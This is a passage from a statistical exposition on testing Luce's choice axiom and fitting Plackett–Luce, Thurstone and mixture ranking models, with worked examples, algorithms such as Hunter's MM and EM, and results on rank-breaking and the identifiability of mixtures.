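Testing the axiom with complete rankings takes far fewer people. With three options, the axiom requires the odds of ranking A above B among people who put C first to equal the odds of ranking A first rather than B in the whole population. In the two-group population, if each group follows the Plackett–Luce model, these odds are 0.45 and 1.64. About 110 rankings give a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference this large. However, the test assumes that people would choose from a smaller menu as their ranking implies. If somebody's preference between A and B changes when C is available, we can't detect the change from a single ranking of all three.

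These figures apply to an analyst who knows which violation to look for. Seshadri and Ugander ask how many observations a test needs if it has to work for every possible violation. They measure the size δ of a violation by the largest difference in probability, over all events, between people's actual behaviour and the closest version of Luce's model. With m options and every possible menu, the number of observations must grow at least as fast as

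√(m 2<sup>m</sup>) / ((log m)<sup>5/2</sup> δ<sup>2</sup>).

The requirement eventually doubles with every two options added, so a fully general test is infeasible when the number of options, m, is large. Ten options already give 1,013 menus of two or more options.

The proof starts with people who choose every option in a menu equally often. It then raises some choice probabilities and lowers others around a cycle of options and menus, keeping each option's overall popularity the same. Each cycle can run in two directions, so every additional cycle doubles the number of possible violations. A tester who doesn't know the directions needs a large sample to distinguish the data from equal choice.

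If only pairs are compared, the bound is much smaller and grows like m/δ<sup>2</sup>. For a single cycle of pairs (A against B, B against C, and so on back to A), it does not grow with the number of options. Seshadri and Ugander suggest that an experimenter with a small budget might test such a cycle first. These are lower bounds, though, and don't guarantee that a test with so few observations exists.

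Practical tests of the axiom have existed since 1977. The best known, by Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden, compares estimates from the model fitted with and without one option. It is designed to detect one kind of violation, and it has performed poorly. In simulations by Simon Cheng and Scott Long, which Seshadri and Ugander report, tests of this kind often rejected Luce's model when it had generated the data, even in extremely large samples, and often failed to reject it when it had not. An analyst who uses such a test should first run it on data simulated from the fitted model to see how often it wrongly rejects the model.

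### Comparing fitted and observed frequencies

Someone who already has rankings can fit the Plackett–Luce model to them and compare its predictions with the data. Researchers usually do this for pairs of options, comparing how often the model ranks one above the other with how often people did.

Pairwise comparisons alone may not be enough to detect a violation of the axiom. In the two-group population, A beats B and C with probability 0.535 each, and B beats C with probability 0.5. The Bradley–Terry model fits these three probabilities perfectly with weights of 1.15, 1 and 1 for A, B and C, so collecting more pairwise data would not help.

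Full rankings do reveal it. The best single Plackett–Luce model for the two-group population has weights of about 1.035, 1 and 1, and it predicts that A beats B 50.9% of the time instead of the actual 53.5%. By the ordinary margin of error for a poll, it would take about 1,300 rankings to notice this gap. But the fitted and observed frequencies come from the same ballots and tend to move together, so it is better to simulate many data sets from the fitted model and see how large the gaps usually are. By that standard, around 100 rankings are enough to show that A's Borda score is too high for the model.

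We can also compare how often the fitted model and the population put each option in each place. The model puts A in the middle 34% of the time, but only 17% of the population does. People tend to put A either first or last, and a model with one score per option cannot represent this.

For paired data, Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, give a formal test. With m options and k comparisons of each pair, the smallest typical deviation it can reliably detect shrinks like 1/√(mk), so doubling the number of options halves the comparisons needed per pair. The total number of comparisons then grows at the same rate as Seshadri and Ugander's lower bound for pairs. Makur and Singh tried the test on one-day cricket internationals between eight national teams from 1999 to 2017. The Bradley–Terry model failed for most of the periods tested, partly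 because it doesn't account for home advantage. It did better on American football results for 15 teams, at least over short periods. It failed over longer ones, probably because the teams' strengths had changed, so that the data mixed different years instead of different voters.

### Sushi, puzzles and dots

Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2018), in *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment*, compared fitted and observed frequencies on three sets of rankings. In the first, 5,000 restaurant customers in Japan ranked the same ten kinds of sushi. The other two came from tasks with a correct answer. In one, people ranked four sliding-tile puzzles (8-puzzles) by their distance in moves from the solution. In the other, they ranked four pictures by the number of dots, with around 200 dots in each. Each of these two tasks had four levels of difficulty, with 40 sets of items per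 level. About 20 people ranked each set, which gave 3,200 rankings per task.

The researchers fitted three models:

- **Mallows.** This is Condorcet's model of voters' errors with one addition: if the pairwise judgements form a cycle, the model discards them and draws again.
- **Plackett–Luce.** Each item has its own score, and the noise has the same spread for all items.
- **Normal.** Each item has its own score and its own spread, which makes 20 parameters for ten kinds of sushi.

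The normal model matched the observed pairwise frequencies best on all three data sets. For sushi, the Mallows model overestimated some frequencies and underestimated others, and Plackett–Luce also deviated clearly from the data. In the normal model, sea urchin had the largest spread, which makes sense for a food that people tend to love or hate, and tuna roll had the smallest. Fatty tuna was the clear favourite, and the model predicted that it would beat second-ranked ordinary tuna with probability 0.692. In the puzzle task, people found it harder to compare two puzzles that were both far from the solution.

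The spreads probably matter more here than the bell curve. Normal and Gumbel noise give nearly the same predictions for pairs when every item has the same spread. When the spreads differ, the chance that one item beats another depends, as in Thurstone's law, on the difference between their scores divided by their combined spread. Suppose two items have a score of 0 and spreads of 1 and 3, and a third has a score of −2 and a spread of 1. The first two tie with each other, but the first beats the third 92% of the time and the second beats it only 74% of the time. This violates Luce's axiom, which requires two items that tie to do equally well against any third.

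The evidence has some weaknesses. Mao and colleagues judge the fit from plots of the same data they used to fit the model, and they report no measure of overall error. They respond to the concern about overfitting by pointing out that 20 parameters are very few for 5,000 rankings, which is convincing for the sushi data. For the puzzles and dots, they pooled 40 different sets of items at each level, so the estimated noise may include differences between the sets.

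### Checking the fit on new rankings

A safer comparison fits the models to some of the people's rankings and tests them on the rest, usually by the average log probability each model gives to the held-out rankings. A more flexible model that has only fitted noise in the first group will do badly on the second.

In the two-group population, the true distribution scores −1.722 per ranking and the best single Plackett–Luce model scores −1.792. A model that treats all six rankings as equally likely also scores −1.792, to three decimal places, so fitting one set of weights to everybody achieves almost nothing. Over 100 held-out rankings, the difference of 0.07 per ranking makes the data about 1,000 times as probable under the true distribution as under the single model. With 200 held-out rankings, the average difference is nearly three standard errors. In practice, the analyst also needs enough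 rankings to fit a rival model, such as a two-group mixture.

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, apply the same idea to pairs. Their test estimates scores from one part of the comparisons and measures the misfit on the other. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of results simulated from models that satisfy the assumptions. They tried the test on votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, where people compare the answers of two language models. About 10% of random splits of the data exceeded the threshold for the Bradley–Terry model when there were few chatbots, and around 60% did when there were 21. A score that works well for a handful of options may therefore fail for a longer list, so the test is worth repeating as the list grows.

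### Differences between people or changes within them

A failed test does not show that the population contains groups with different tastes. Plackett–Luce also fitted worse than the normal model on the puzzles and dots, where everybody was trying to find the same correct order. Data from a group cannot show where its variation comes from, and two very different populations would produce the same choices from every menu as the two-group population.

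| Population | Who obeys Luce's axiom | Gives the same answer twice to "A or B?" |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups with weights (8, 1, 1) and (2, 9, 9) | everybody | 75% |
| Six groups, each with its own fixed ranking | everybody | 100% |
| Identical people who draw a new ranking on each occasion | nobody | 50% |

In the population with fixed rankings, 22.5% of people hold each of the two rankings with A first (A over B over C, and A over C over B), about 8.5% hold each of the two with A in the middle, and 19% hold each of the two with A last. In the population of identical people, each person draws a ranking with these same probabilities. If everybody answers only once, all three populations produce the same distribution of data, so even a very large sample cannot distinguish them. A mixture model with two groups would fit all three equally well, so a good fit would not prove that there are two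 kinds of people.

A population can also satisfy Luce's axiom exactly even though none of its members chooses at random. This happens, for example, if everyone has a fixed ranking and each ranking's share of the population is the probability that the Plackett–Luce model gives it for weights of 6, 3 and 1.

Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2021) point out in *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone’s Individual Preferences* that people who all satisfy one theory of decision making can collectively behave as though they satisfied a competing one. Larger samples, better data and replications can't correct the error of inferring the wrong theory from this behaviour, because it arises at the level of the population. They object that researchers routinely test theories about individuals on pooled data. Researchers dispute how often this has led to false conclusions. Chen and colleagues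 cite a 2016 exchange in which Davis-Stober, Regenwetter and others argued that reported violations of rationality might be artefacts of aggregation. Konstantinos Tsetsos and colleagues, who had reported the violations, replied that theirs were not.

The obvious remedy is to ask the same people again. If 100 people each answer "A or B?" twice, the three rates in the table are easy to tell apart, provided that the second answer is independent of the first. People remember what they said and like to be consistent, so it is best to leave time between the questions or mix the repeats in with other questions. Two answers per person can show how much of the variation lies within people, but testing whether a particular person obeys the axiom may take hundreds of their answers for each menu. It is feasible to collect that many judgements of brightness, but hardly that many votes.

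Repeated answers do not separate taste from error either, since someone who believes a false rumour about A will give the same answer every time. But they do help show how a group's decision would affect its members. If people have fixed rankings, choosing A over B permanently disappoints the 46% who prefer B. If people are instead identical and their preferences vary, each of them prefers A slightly more often than B, so there is no lasting minority.

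## Fitting one model to everyone: what Luce's model saves and what it costs

Analysts often fit a single Plackett–Luce model even to a population that violates Luce's axiom, because it is much easier to fit than the alternatives. The way the model is fitted helps explain what they give up.

### The likelihood

Maximum likelihood looks for the weights that make the observed ballots most probable. A ballot with *m* options is a series of *m* − 1 choices, and each choice follows the ratio formula. The log-likelihood is therefore a sum with one short term per choice:

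ℓ(θ) = sum over all choices of [θ<sub>chosen</sub> − log(sum of e<sup>θ<sub>j</sub></sup> over the options j still available)].

For 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi there are 45,000 such terms, which is very little work for a computer.

The function is also concave in the scores, because each term is a linear part minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is convex. Any local maximum is therefore a global maximum, and any method that keeps climbing will approach the highest value. This depends on using scores, which are logarithms of the weights, because the function is not concave in the weights themselves. Adding the same number to every score leaves the function unchanged, so the analyst has to fix one score at zero or make the weights sum to 1.

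### Hunter's algorithm

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives a procedure that is simple enough to do by hand. Count the ballots on which each option is not last, start from any positive weights, and repeat two steps:

1. For each option, go through every stage of every ballot at which it was still available. Divide 1 by the total weight of the available options at that stage, and add up the results.
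2. Divide the option's count by this sum to get its new weight.

In the 55–45 profile, the counts are 55 for A, 100 for B and 45 for C. If all three weights start at 1/3, the total weight at the first stage of every ballot is 1. A is still available at the second stage only on the 45 ballots that start with B, where the total is 2/3. A's new weight is therefore 55/(100 + 45 × 3/2) = 55/167.5, or 0.328. The same calculation gives 100/182.5 = 0.548 for B and 45/250 = 0.180 for C. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.311, 0.519 and 0.170. After five rounds, all three are within 0.001 of their final values, 0.268, 0.571 and 0.161.

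"MM" stands for minorize–maximize. The logarithms of the totals make the likelihood awkward to maximise, because each total mixes several weights. Hunter replaces them using the inequality

−log x ≥ 1 − log y − x/y,

where y is the current total and x is the new one. The result is a simpler function that never exceeds the log-likelihood and touches it at the current weights. In the simpler function each weight appears separately, and the two steps above find its maximum. Since the log-likelihood is at least as high as the simpler function everywhere, moving to that maximum can't lower it.

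Hunter tried the MM algorithm on the 36 races of the 2002 NASCAR season, with 83 drivers. It took 26 rounds and about 220,000 arithmetic operations. A version of Newton's method took ten rounds but 14 million operations, because each round inverts a large matrix. On other data, the MM algorithm can be much slower and sometimes needs several hundred rounds. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) shows that it converges at essentially the same rate as ordinary gradient descent.

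*Fast and Accurate Inference of Plackett–Luce Models*, by Maystre and Grossglauser, gives a faster method based on a token that jumps between the options at random. Each time a voter picks an option, the token's rate of jumping to it from each option the voter passed over rises by 1 divided by the total weight of the options available. If the share of time the token spends on each option equals the weight used to set the rates, those weights are the maximum-likelihood estimate, because the condition for the flows to balance is the same as the condition for a maximum. The method can start from equal weights and repeatedly replace them with the resulting shares. For the 55–45 profile, the first pass gives 0.328, 0.550 and 0.121, and the third gives 0.268, 0.572 and 0.161. On five real data sets, this method was consistently faster than its competitors.

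Research on faster algorithms has continued. Gu and Yin, in *Fast Algorithm for Generalized Multinomial Models with Ranking Data*, extend the Markov-chain idea to a wider family of models, and *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) adapts Newman's iteration for pairs to rankings. For a few thousand ballots and a few dozen options, the choice of algorithm hardly matters, and the free R package StatRank includes Hunter's.

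### When no set of weights is best

The likelihood may have no maximum. Suppose the 45 supporters of B in the 55–45 profile move C to last place, so that 55 voters rank A over B over C and 45 rank B over A over C. Every voter now ranks C last, so the likelihood rises whenever C's weight falls. If A and B split the remaining weight 55 to 45, the model gives A over B over C a probability of 0.533 when C's weight is 0.01 and 0.548 when it is 0.001. The probability approaches 0.55 but would reach it only if C's weight were zero, where C's score is minus infinity.

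Lester Ford found the exact condition in 1957. However we split the options into two groups, at least one voter must rank some option in the second group above some option in the first. Equivalently, a chain of individual preferences must lead from every option to every other. The original 55–45 profile passes, because some voters rank A over B, some B over C, and some C over A. The altered profile fails on the split between C and the rest.

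Hunter's NASCAR data failed too, because four of the original 87 drivers came last in every race they entered. Hunter removed those four. Failures are common in small groups. With weights of 6, 3 and 1, C comes last on 70.7% of ballots, so all five members of a committee would rank C last about 18% of the time.

Removing options is an odd remedy when the purpose is to rank them. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026), which fits the model to product recommendations made by an AI system, instead uses a ridge penalty. This subtracts from the log-likelihood an amount that grows with the squares of the scores, which keeps the estimated scores finite. A Bayesian prior on the weights has a similar effect. Azari Soufiani and colleagues thought that a prior would be hard to justify in many social choice settings, presumably because a vote should reflect only the voters' opinions. A penalty that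 treats all options alike seems fairly harmless if analysts only need the order, but C's score then depends largely on the size of the penalty, so how far C is behind the other options means little.

Options that appear on few ballots also need care, even when a finite solution exists. One NASCAR driver entered a single race, finished fourth, and received a score of 4.15. Another averaged twelfth place over 36 races and scored 2.08. The first score has a standard error of 1.57, but Hunter warns against taking such errors too literally, since there is always some chance that the estimate will be infinite. A website that sorts films by score would have the same problem with a film that only three people have ranked.

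### The fit of the 55–45 profile

At the maximum, the number of times the model expects each option to be picked, over all stages of all ballots, equals the number of times voters picked it. Writing a, b and c for the three weights, which sum to 1, we need

100a + 45a/(a + c) = 55,

100b + 55b/(b + c) = 100,

100c + 55c/(b + c) + 45c/(a + c) = 45.

The weights a = 0.2685, b = 0.5708 and c = 0.1607 satisfy all three equations. The left-hand sides are 26.85 + 28.15 = 55, 57.08 + 42.92 = 100, and 16.07 + 12.08 + 16.85 = 45.

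The first equation shows why the model fits poorly. Voters picked A 55 times at the first stage and never at the second. The model has only one weight for A, so it can match the total of 55 but not how it splits between the stages. It predicts about 27 first places for A, and about 28 wins for A over C among the 45 voters who put B first, although all 45 prefer C.

Fitting the model from the bottom of the ballot, by applying Luce's rule to rejections, gives quite different results:

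| Ranking | Voters | Fit from the top | Fit from the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B over C | 55% | 21% | 32% |
| A over C over B | 0% | 6% | 14% |
| B over A over C | 0% | 36% | 32% |
| B over C over A | 45% | 21% | 14% |
| C over A over B | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| C over B over A | 0% | 11% | 4% |

Applied from the top down, the model makes B over A over C the most likely ranking, although no voter holds it. It gives A a 27% chance of first place, although 55% of voters rank A first, and gives C a 16% chance, although no voter ranks C first.

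Fitting the model from the bottom of each ranking upward makes A the winner instead. A's rejection weight is 0.176, just below B's 0.177 and well below C's 0.647. The ballots are about 80 times as probable under this fit as under the other, although both fits are poor.

A smaller example explains the reversal. One voter ranks A over B over C, and another ranks C over B over A. All three options have the same average position, but fitting the model from the top gives B √2 (about 1.41) times the weight of each of the others. Fitting it from the bottom gives B 1.41 times their rejection weight, so B comes last. An option gains from avoiding last place in the top-down fit and from reaching first place in the bottom-up fit. In the 55–45 profile, B is never last and A is usually first.

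The order of the scores can be correct even when the model fits poorly. Maystre and Grossglauser mention a result by Rajkumar and Agarwal that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pairwise comparisons recovers the correct order even if the data come from another model, such as Thurstone's, as long as a "low-noise" condition holds. But that result assumes that a correct order exists. If the voters simply want different things, the choice between A and B here depends on a technical assumption about which end of the ballot people fill in first.

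### Normal noise

Normal noise has no preferred direction, so it avoids this particular problem. The trouble is that its likelihood has no simple formula. The probability of ranking 1 over 2 over … over m is

∫ … ∫ f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub> − θ<sub>1</sub>) … f<sub>m</sub>(x<sub>m</sub> − θ<sub>m</sub>) dx<sub>1</sub> … dx<sub>m</sub>, over all values with x<sub>1</sub> > x<sub>2</sub> > … > x<sub>m</sub>,

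where f<sub>j</sub> is the density of the noise on option j. With ten options this is a tenfold integral for every distinct ballot.

Thurstone proposed this model in 1927, but in 2012 Azari Soufiani and colleagues still knew of no efficient way to compute its maximum-likelihood estimate. They first showed that the log-likelihood is concave in the scores if the noise for each option has a fixed shape and a log-concave density (one whose logarithm is concave). The noise can differ between options, for example by having a larger fixed spread for one than for another. The proof treats a ranking as a set of linear inequalities between scores and noise, and uses András Prékopa's theorem that the probability of satisfying such inequalities is log-concave. Normal, Gumbel and Laplace noise qualify. The paper's introduction also lists Cauchy noise, but the Cauchy density has tails too heavy for it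 to be log-concave, so the theorem does not apply.

Their second theorem shows that, with one score fixed at zero, the set of best-fitting scores is bounded if and only if the ballots satisfy Ford's condition. Each ballot that ranks j above k limits how far k's score can exceed j's, because too large a gap would make that ballot too improbable. When chains of such preferences link each pair of options in both directions, every difference in scores is limited. A third result shows that if several solutions fit equally well and none contains a tie, they all put the options in the same order.

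To find the maximum, they used Monte Carlo expectation–maximization. The method treats each voter's unseen values for the options as missing data and alternates between filling them in and updating the scores. For normal noise with a fixed spread, one round works as follows:

1. For each voter, start with any values that agree with the voter's ranking.
2. Pick an option at random and redraw its value from its normal distribution, cut off so that the value stays between those of its neighbours in the ranking.
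3. Repeat this many times and average the values drawn for each option.
4. Average over all voters. The result is the option's new score.

Sampling introduces some error, so the theorems guarantee convergence only for an exact version of the averaging. But a collective ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so the analyst can stop once the gaps between scores are much larger than the error. In simulations with five and ten options, three rounds with 4,000 samples were usually enough to infer the order.

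For the 55–45 profile, normal noise with equal spreads still puts B first. B's score is about 0.4 above A's, and A's is about 0.8 above C's, in units of the spread. The model predicts that A beats B 39% of the time instead of 55%. Normal noise removes the asymmetry between top and bottom, but one score per option still doesn't fit a divided population.

### Sushi and election ballots

The obvious next step is to estimate a separate spread for each option, as Mao and colleagues did in their sushi comparison. Azari Soufiani and colleagues had already tried this in 2012 on small samples from the sushi rankings and from Nicolaus Tideman's data on an election with 280 voters and 15 candidates. Voters in the election ranked only some candidates, and the researchers treated the unranked candidates as lower than the ranked ones. The table shows the difference between the normal model and Plackett–Luce,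 with standard deviations in brackets.

| Measure | Sushi, 10 rankings | Sushi, 50 rankings | Election, 10 rankings | Election, 50 rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in log-likelihood | 8.8 (4.2) | 22.6 (6.3) | 9.4 (10.6) | 44.8 (15.8) |
| Gain on 100 other rankings | −56.1 (89.5) | 40.1 (5.1) | 91.3 (103.8) | 87.4 (30.5) |
| AIC | −7.6 (8.4) | −35.2 (12.6) | −8.8 (21.2) | −79.6 (31.6) |
| BIC | 5.4 (8.4) | −6.1 (12.6) | 4.2 (21.2) | −50.5 (31.6) |

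AIC and BIC measure fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and negative numbers favour the normal model. With 50 rankings, the normal model does better on every measure, though its lead on BIC for sushi is small. The gain of 40.1 on new sushi rankings makes a typical one about 1.5 times as probable. With ten rankings, the results are too variable to favour either model. The AIC figures also seem to favour the normal model too much. They imply a penalty of 10 points, but the BIC figures imply that the normal model has ten extra parameters, for which the AIC penalty would normally be 20. With that correction, the normal model is still ahead with 50 rankings but not with ten.

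The guarantees no longer hold if the spreads are estimated, because the theorems assume that the shape of the noise is fixed. In the 55–45 profile, for example, the fit can then get ever closer to perfect without reaching a maximum, even though the profile satisfies Ford's condition. Suppose B has a score of 1 and C a score of 0, both with tiny spreads, and A has a large spread *s* and a score of 0.126*s*. As *s* grows, A lands above the other two 55% of the time, below them 45%, and almost never between them.

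This fit ranks A first, and any other normal model that closely matched the profile would too, because with independent normal noise, an option that beats another more than half the time must have the higher score. The better model of the voters therefore reverses the order given by the simpler ones.

A second experiment tested the method's stability by comparing the ranking from part of the election data with the ranking from all of it. With half the ballots, the average Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was a little above 0.4. The two rankings therefore disagreed on just under 30% of pairs on average. Azari Soufiani and colleagues call this a fair estimate, but that much disagreement would give a losing candidate reason to doubt the result.

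The method was also slow. On a 2.7 GHz Intel i5 computer, it took 13.3 seconds per voter for 100 rounds on the election data, or about an hour for all 280 ballots. At the same rate, 5,000 ballots would take more than 18 hours.

### Breaking rankings into pairs

Most of that time goes to sampling values that agree with whole rankings. Pairs are much easier, because with normal noise the chance that one option beats another depends only on the difference between their scores and can be looked up directly. This suggests breaking each ballot into pairs, so that A over B over C becomes A over B, A over C, and B over C. With ten options, 5,000 ballots reduce to 90 counts. After counting, the remaining calculations take no longer for a million voters than for a hundred.

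Using only neighbouring pairs biases the estimates, even though the other pairs on each ballot follow from them. Suppose the Plackett–Luce model is correct, with weights 6, 3 and 1 for A, B and C, so that A should beat C at odds of 6 to 1. A is directly above C on 40.7% of ballots and directly below on 11.0%, which gives odds of only 3.7 to 1. The odds are too low because B often lands between A and C when A beats C easily, and those ballots drop out of the count.

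Comparing each ballot's first choice with everything below it works better. A is first on 60% of ballots and C on 10%, which gives the correct odds of 6 to 1. *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues) showed that the same holds for comparing the second choice with everything below it, then the third, and so on. Any combination of these comparisons gives a consistent estimate, which approaches the true weights as ballots accumulate if the model is correct. Using all pairs is one such combination. Neighbouring pairs give a consistent estimate only if all the weights are equal.

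Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, then proved that no other selections of positions give a consistent estimate for Plackett–Luce. The requirement is stricter for normal noise, where only the full set of pairs gives a consistent estimate. The difference comes from whether the noise is symmetric. Luce's rule treats a ranking as a series of new choices from the top down, each among the remaining alternatives, so an analyst may ignore later choices. Symmetric noise, such as normal noise, does not allow this.

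Both papers fit the scores by the method of moments, which chooses the scores that bring the predicted pair frequencies closest to the observed ones. In the 2014 experiments, with five options and normal noise, this was 17 seconds faster than the Monte Carlo method for five rankings and 1,021 seconds faster for 200. Its rankings also had a Kendall correlation with the truth that was 0.01 to 0.04 higher. This is surprising because the method discards information, but sampling error in the Monte Carlo method may explain it.

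Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, maximise a likelihood instead. They multiply the probabilities of all the pairwise comparisons as if they were independent, and the analyst can give more weight to some positions or pairs of options. In their example, comparisons with a ballot's first choice count for 1/3, comparisons between second and third place count for 1/2, and the example uses only pairs that include B. With the same two opposite ballots as before, A over B over C and C over B over A, B beats A with a weight of 1/2 and loses with 1/3. The same is true against C, so B's estimated weight in Luce's model is 1.5 times that of A or C, close to the 1.41 from the full likelihood.

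Their conditions for a consistent estimate match the earlier ones, except that an analyst who weights pairs of options must also give both directions of a pair the same weight and keep all the options connected. The objective is strictly concave for a wide range of noise distributions, including normal noise, as long as the pairs in use connect all the options. In simulations with ten options and normal noise, the method was faster and more accurate than the method of moments. The 2012 run times are therefore mainly of historical interest, at least for noise with fixed spreads.

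For Plackett–Luce itself there is less reason to break up the ballots. Maystre and Grossglauser simulated 64 rankings of 1,024 items, cut into shorter lists, and found that breaking the lists into pairs made the estimates markedly less accurate. The pairs from one ballot are not independent, so standard errors that treat them as independent will also be wrong. But standard errors for the full likelihood can be impractical to compute. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, give a formula that requires computation growing with the factorial of the number of options ranked. Races with 14 horses would require tens of billions of terms, so they did not use the full likelihood there.

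Another option is to sample the weights, which avoids the formula. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) describes a sampler that draws an exponential waiting time for each stage of each ballot, as in the example of the buses, and then redraws the weights given those times. The spread of each weight's samples shows how uncertain that weight is. The sampler needs a prior, which also keeps the weights finite when Ford's condition fails.

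All these guarantees assume that the model is correct. When it isn't, two consistent methods can give different answers however many ballots there are. Azari Soufiani and colleagues saw this in the sushi data, where the method of moments did not converge to the maximum-likelihood fit. In the 55–45 profile, even the winner depends on the method. Comparing only first choices with the rest puts A ahead by 55 to 45, while using all the pairs puts B first.

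## Fitting several groups, and when the data can tell them apart

One set of scores cannot describe a divided population, whichever method produces it. A mixture model assumes instead that the population consists of several groups, each with its own weights. With k groups, the probability of a ranking is

P(ranking) = π<sub>1</sub>P<sub>1</sub>(ranking) + … + π<sub>k</sub>P<sub>k</sub>(ranking),

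where π<sub>r</sub> is group r's share of the population and P<sub>r</sub> is the Plackett–Luce probability with that group's weights. Every group satisfies Luce's axiom, although the population as a whole usually doesn't.

With m options and k groups, each group has m − 1 free weights. The group shares add k − 1 parameters, since they must sum to 1, so the total is km − 1. For ten options, that makes 9 parameters with one group, 19 with two, and 29 with three.

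Two groups are enough to fit the 55–45 profile. Suppose 55% of voters have weights of 10,000, 100 and 1 for A, B and C, and the other 45% have the same weights for B, C and A. Each group then produces its most likely ranking 98% of the time, and more extreme weights bring this as close to 100% as we like.

### The EM algorithm

If the analyst knew which group each voter belonged to, fitting the model would only mean fitting several single models. The expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm treats the memberships as missing data, much as the Monte Carlo version for normal noise treats the voters' unseen values:

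1. Choose starting weights and a starting share for each group.
2. For each ballot, multiply each group's share by the probability that the group gives to the ballot. Dividing by the sum over all groups gives the probability that the ballot came from each group.
3. Set each group's share to the average of its membership probabilities. Refit its weights, counting each ballot as a fraction of a ballot equal to its membership probability.
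4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose we fit two groups to the 55–45 profile, starting with equal shares and with weights of (2, 1, 1) for the first group and (1, 2, 1) for the second. The ranking A over B over C has probability 1/4 in the first group and 1/6 in the second, so each ballot with this ranking belongs to the first group with probability 0.6. By the same calculation, each B-supporter's ballot belongs to the first group with probability 0.25. The first group therefore receives 55 × 0.6 = 33 of the A-supporters' ballots and 45 × 0.25 = 11.25 of the B-supporters' ballots, and its share becomes about 44%.

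Refitting gives the first group weights of 0.527, 0.388 and 0.085, and the second 0.135, 0.687 and 0.179. With these weights, the two membership probabilities move to 0.76 and 0.10. Further rounds push them towards 1 and 0, so the algorithm finds the two camps from the rankings alone.

The weights never converge in this example. Once a group contains only one ranking, it fails Ford's condition, so the likelihood keeps rising as the weights become more extreme. This problem is common in mixtures because the members of a group agree with each other more than the whole population does.

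### Starting points

The likelihood of a mixture is not concave, even in the scores. Swapping the names of the two groups gives a solution that fits exactly as well, so the likelihood has at least two equally high peaks. If the shares are equal, both groups have the same scores halfway between the peaks, so the mixture there is a single Plackett–Luce model. That model fits a divided population worse, so the likelihood dips between the peaks, which a concave function cannot do.

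Peaks that differ only in the groups' names are harmless, but others can matter. Suppose three blocs of equal size hold the three rankings of a Condorcet cycle. A two-group model can give one bloc its own group and combine the other two, and the three ways to do this fit equally well. If one bloc is slightly larger, the three solutions no longer fit equally well, but the one the algorithm reaches may still depend on its starting point.

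EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop at a local maximum or fail to move at all. If both groups start with the same weights, EM assigns them equal fractions of every ballot and they stay identical. Analysts therefore usually run the algorithm many times from random starting weights and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, replace the random start with a rough sorting of the ballots. They turn each ranking into a list of its pairwise results, compress the lists to a few dimensions, and divide them into clusters. They then compute each cluster's starting scores from the log odds for each pair, and refit with a weighted version of Maystre and Grossglauser's token method. They prove that the start is accurate when the groups are far enough apart compared with the noise, but this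 doesn't guarantee that EM reaches the highest peak of the likelihood. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) calls the methods for mixtures mostly empirical and lists efficient algorithms with proven convergence as future research.

### When different groups produce the same rankings

The other difficulty is that two different sets of groups may produce the same distribution of rankings. The groups are then not identifiable, even with unlimited data and a perfect algorithm.

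The population with weights of (8, 1, 1) and (2, 9, 9) has this problem. Here are three mixtures, with each group's weights for A, B and C scaled to sum to 1:

| Share of first group | First group's weights | Second group's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.901, 0.050, 0.050 | 0.150, 0.425, 0.425 |
| 50% | 0.800, 0.100, 0.100 | 0.100, 0.450, 0.450 |
| 59% | 0.731, 0.134, 0.134 | 0.050, 0.475, 0.475 |

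The middle row is the original population. All three mixtures rank A first 45% of the time, second 17% and last 38%, with B and C equally likely to come in either order. Every ranking therefore has the same probability in all three, apart from rounding. In other mixtures from the same family, the share of A's supporters ranges from 33% to 66%, so even a million ballots could not settle whether they are a minority or a majority.

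Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that k groups are never identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer options. Two groups therefore need at least four options, and three groups need at least six.

The reason is that a short ranking contains too little information. Suppose that within each group, every option except A has the same weight. Then only A's position in a ranking is informative. With m options, A has m possible positions, whose frequencies sum to 1, so the data contain m − 1 independent numbers. The mixture has one weight for A in each of the k groups and k − 1 free group shares, which makes 2k − 1 unknowns. If m is at most 2k − 1, there are fewer numbers than unknowns, and many mixtures fit equally well. Zhao and colleagues use populations of this kind in their proof and construct two different mixtures that produce the same distribution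 of rankings.

For two groups, the threshold is exactly four options, which are always enough to identify the groups, apart from their names. Suppose the groups are equally large and a fourth option, D, is as popular as B and C in each group, so that the weights are (8, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 9, 9, 9). About 650 rankings are enough to estimate the first group's share with a standard error of five percentage points, compared with 100 if we could see which group each person belonged to.

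For three or more groups, nobody has proved that 2k options are always enough, although Zhao and colleagues conjecture it. They do prove a weaker result. With at least six options, k groups are *generically* identifiable if

k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. "Generically" means that some sets of weights and shares may be ambiguous, but parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would be ambiguous with probability zero. With ten options the limit is 24 groups, although the first theorem implies that some ambiguous cases exist for six or more groups.

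This is only partly reassuring. The theorem assumes unlimited data, and with a real sample, groups close to an ambiguous case can be almost impossible to separate. Ambiguous cases may also arise in practice. The ones in the proof describe people who disagree about one option and are indifferent among the rest, which is close to how a referendum or an election with one polarising candidate might look.

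### Pairs, short ballots and voter features

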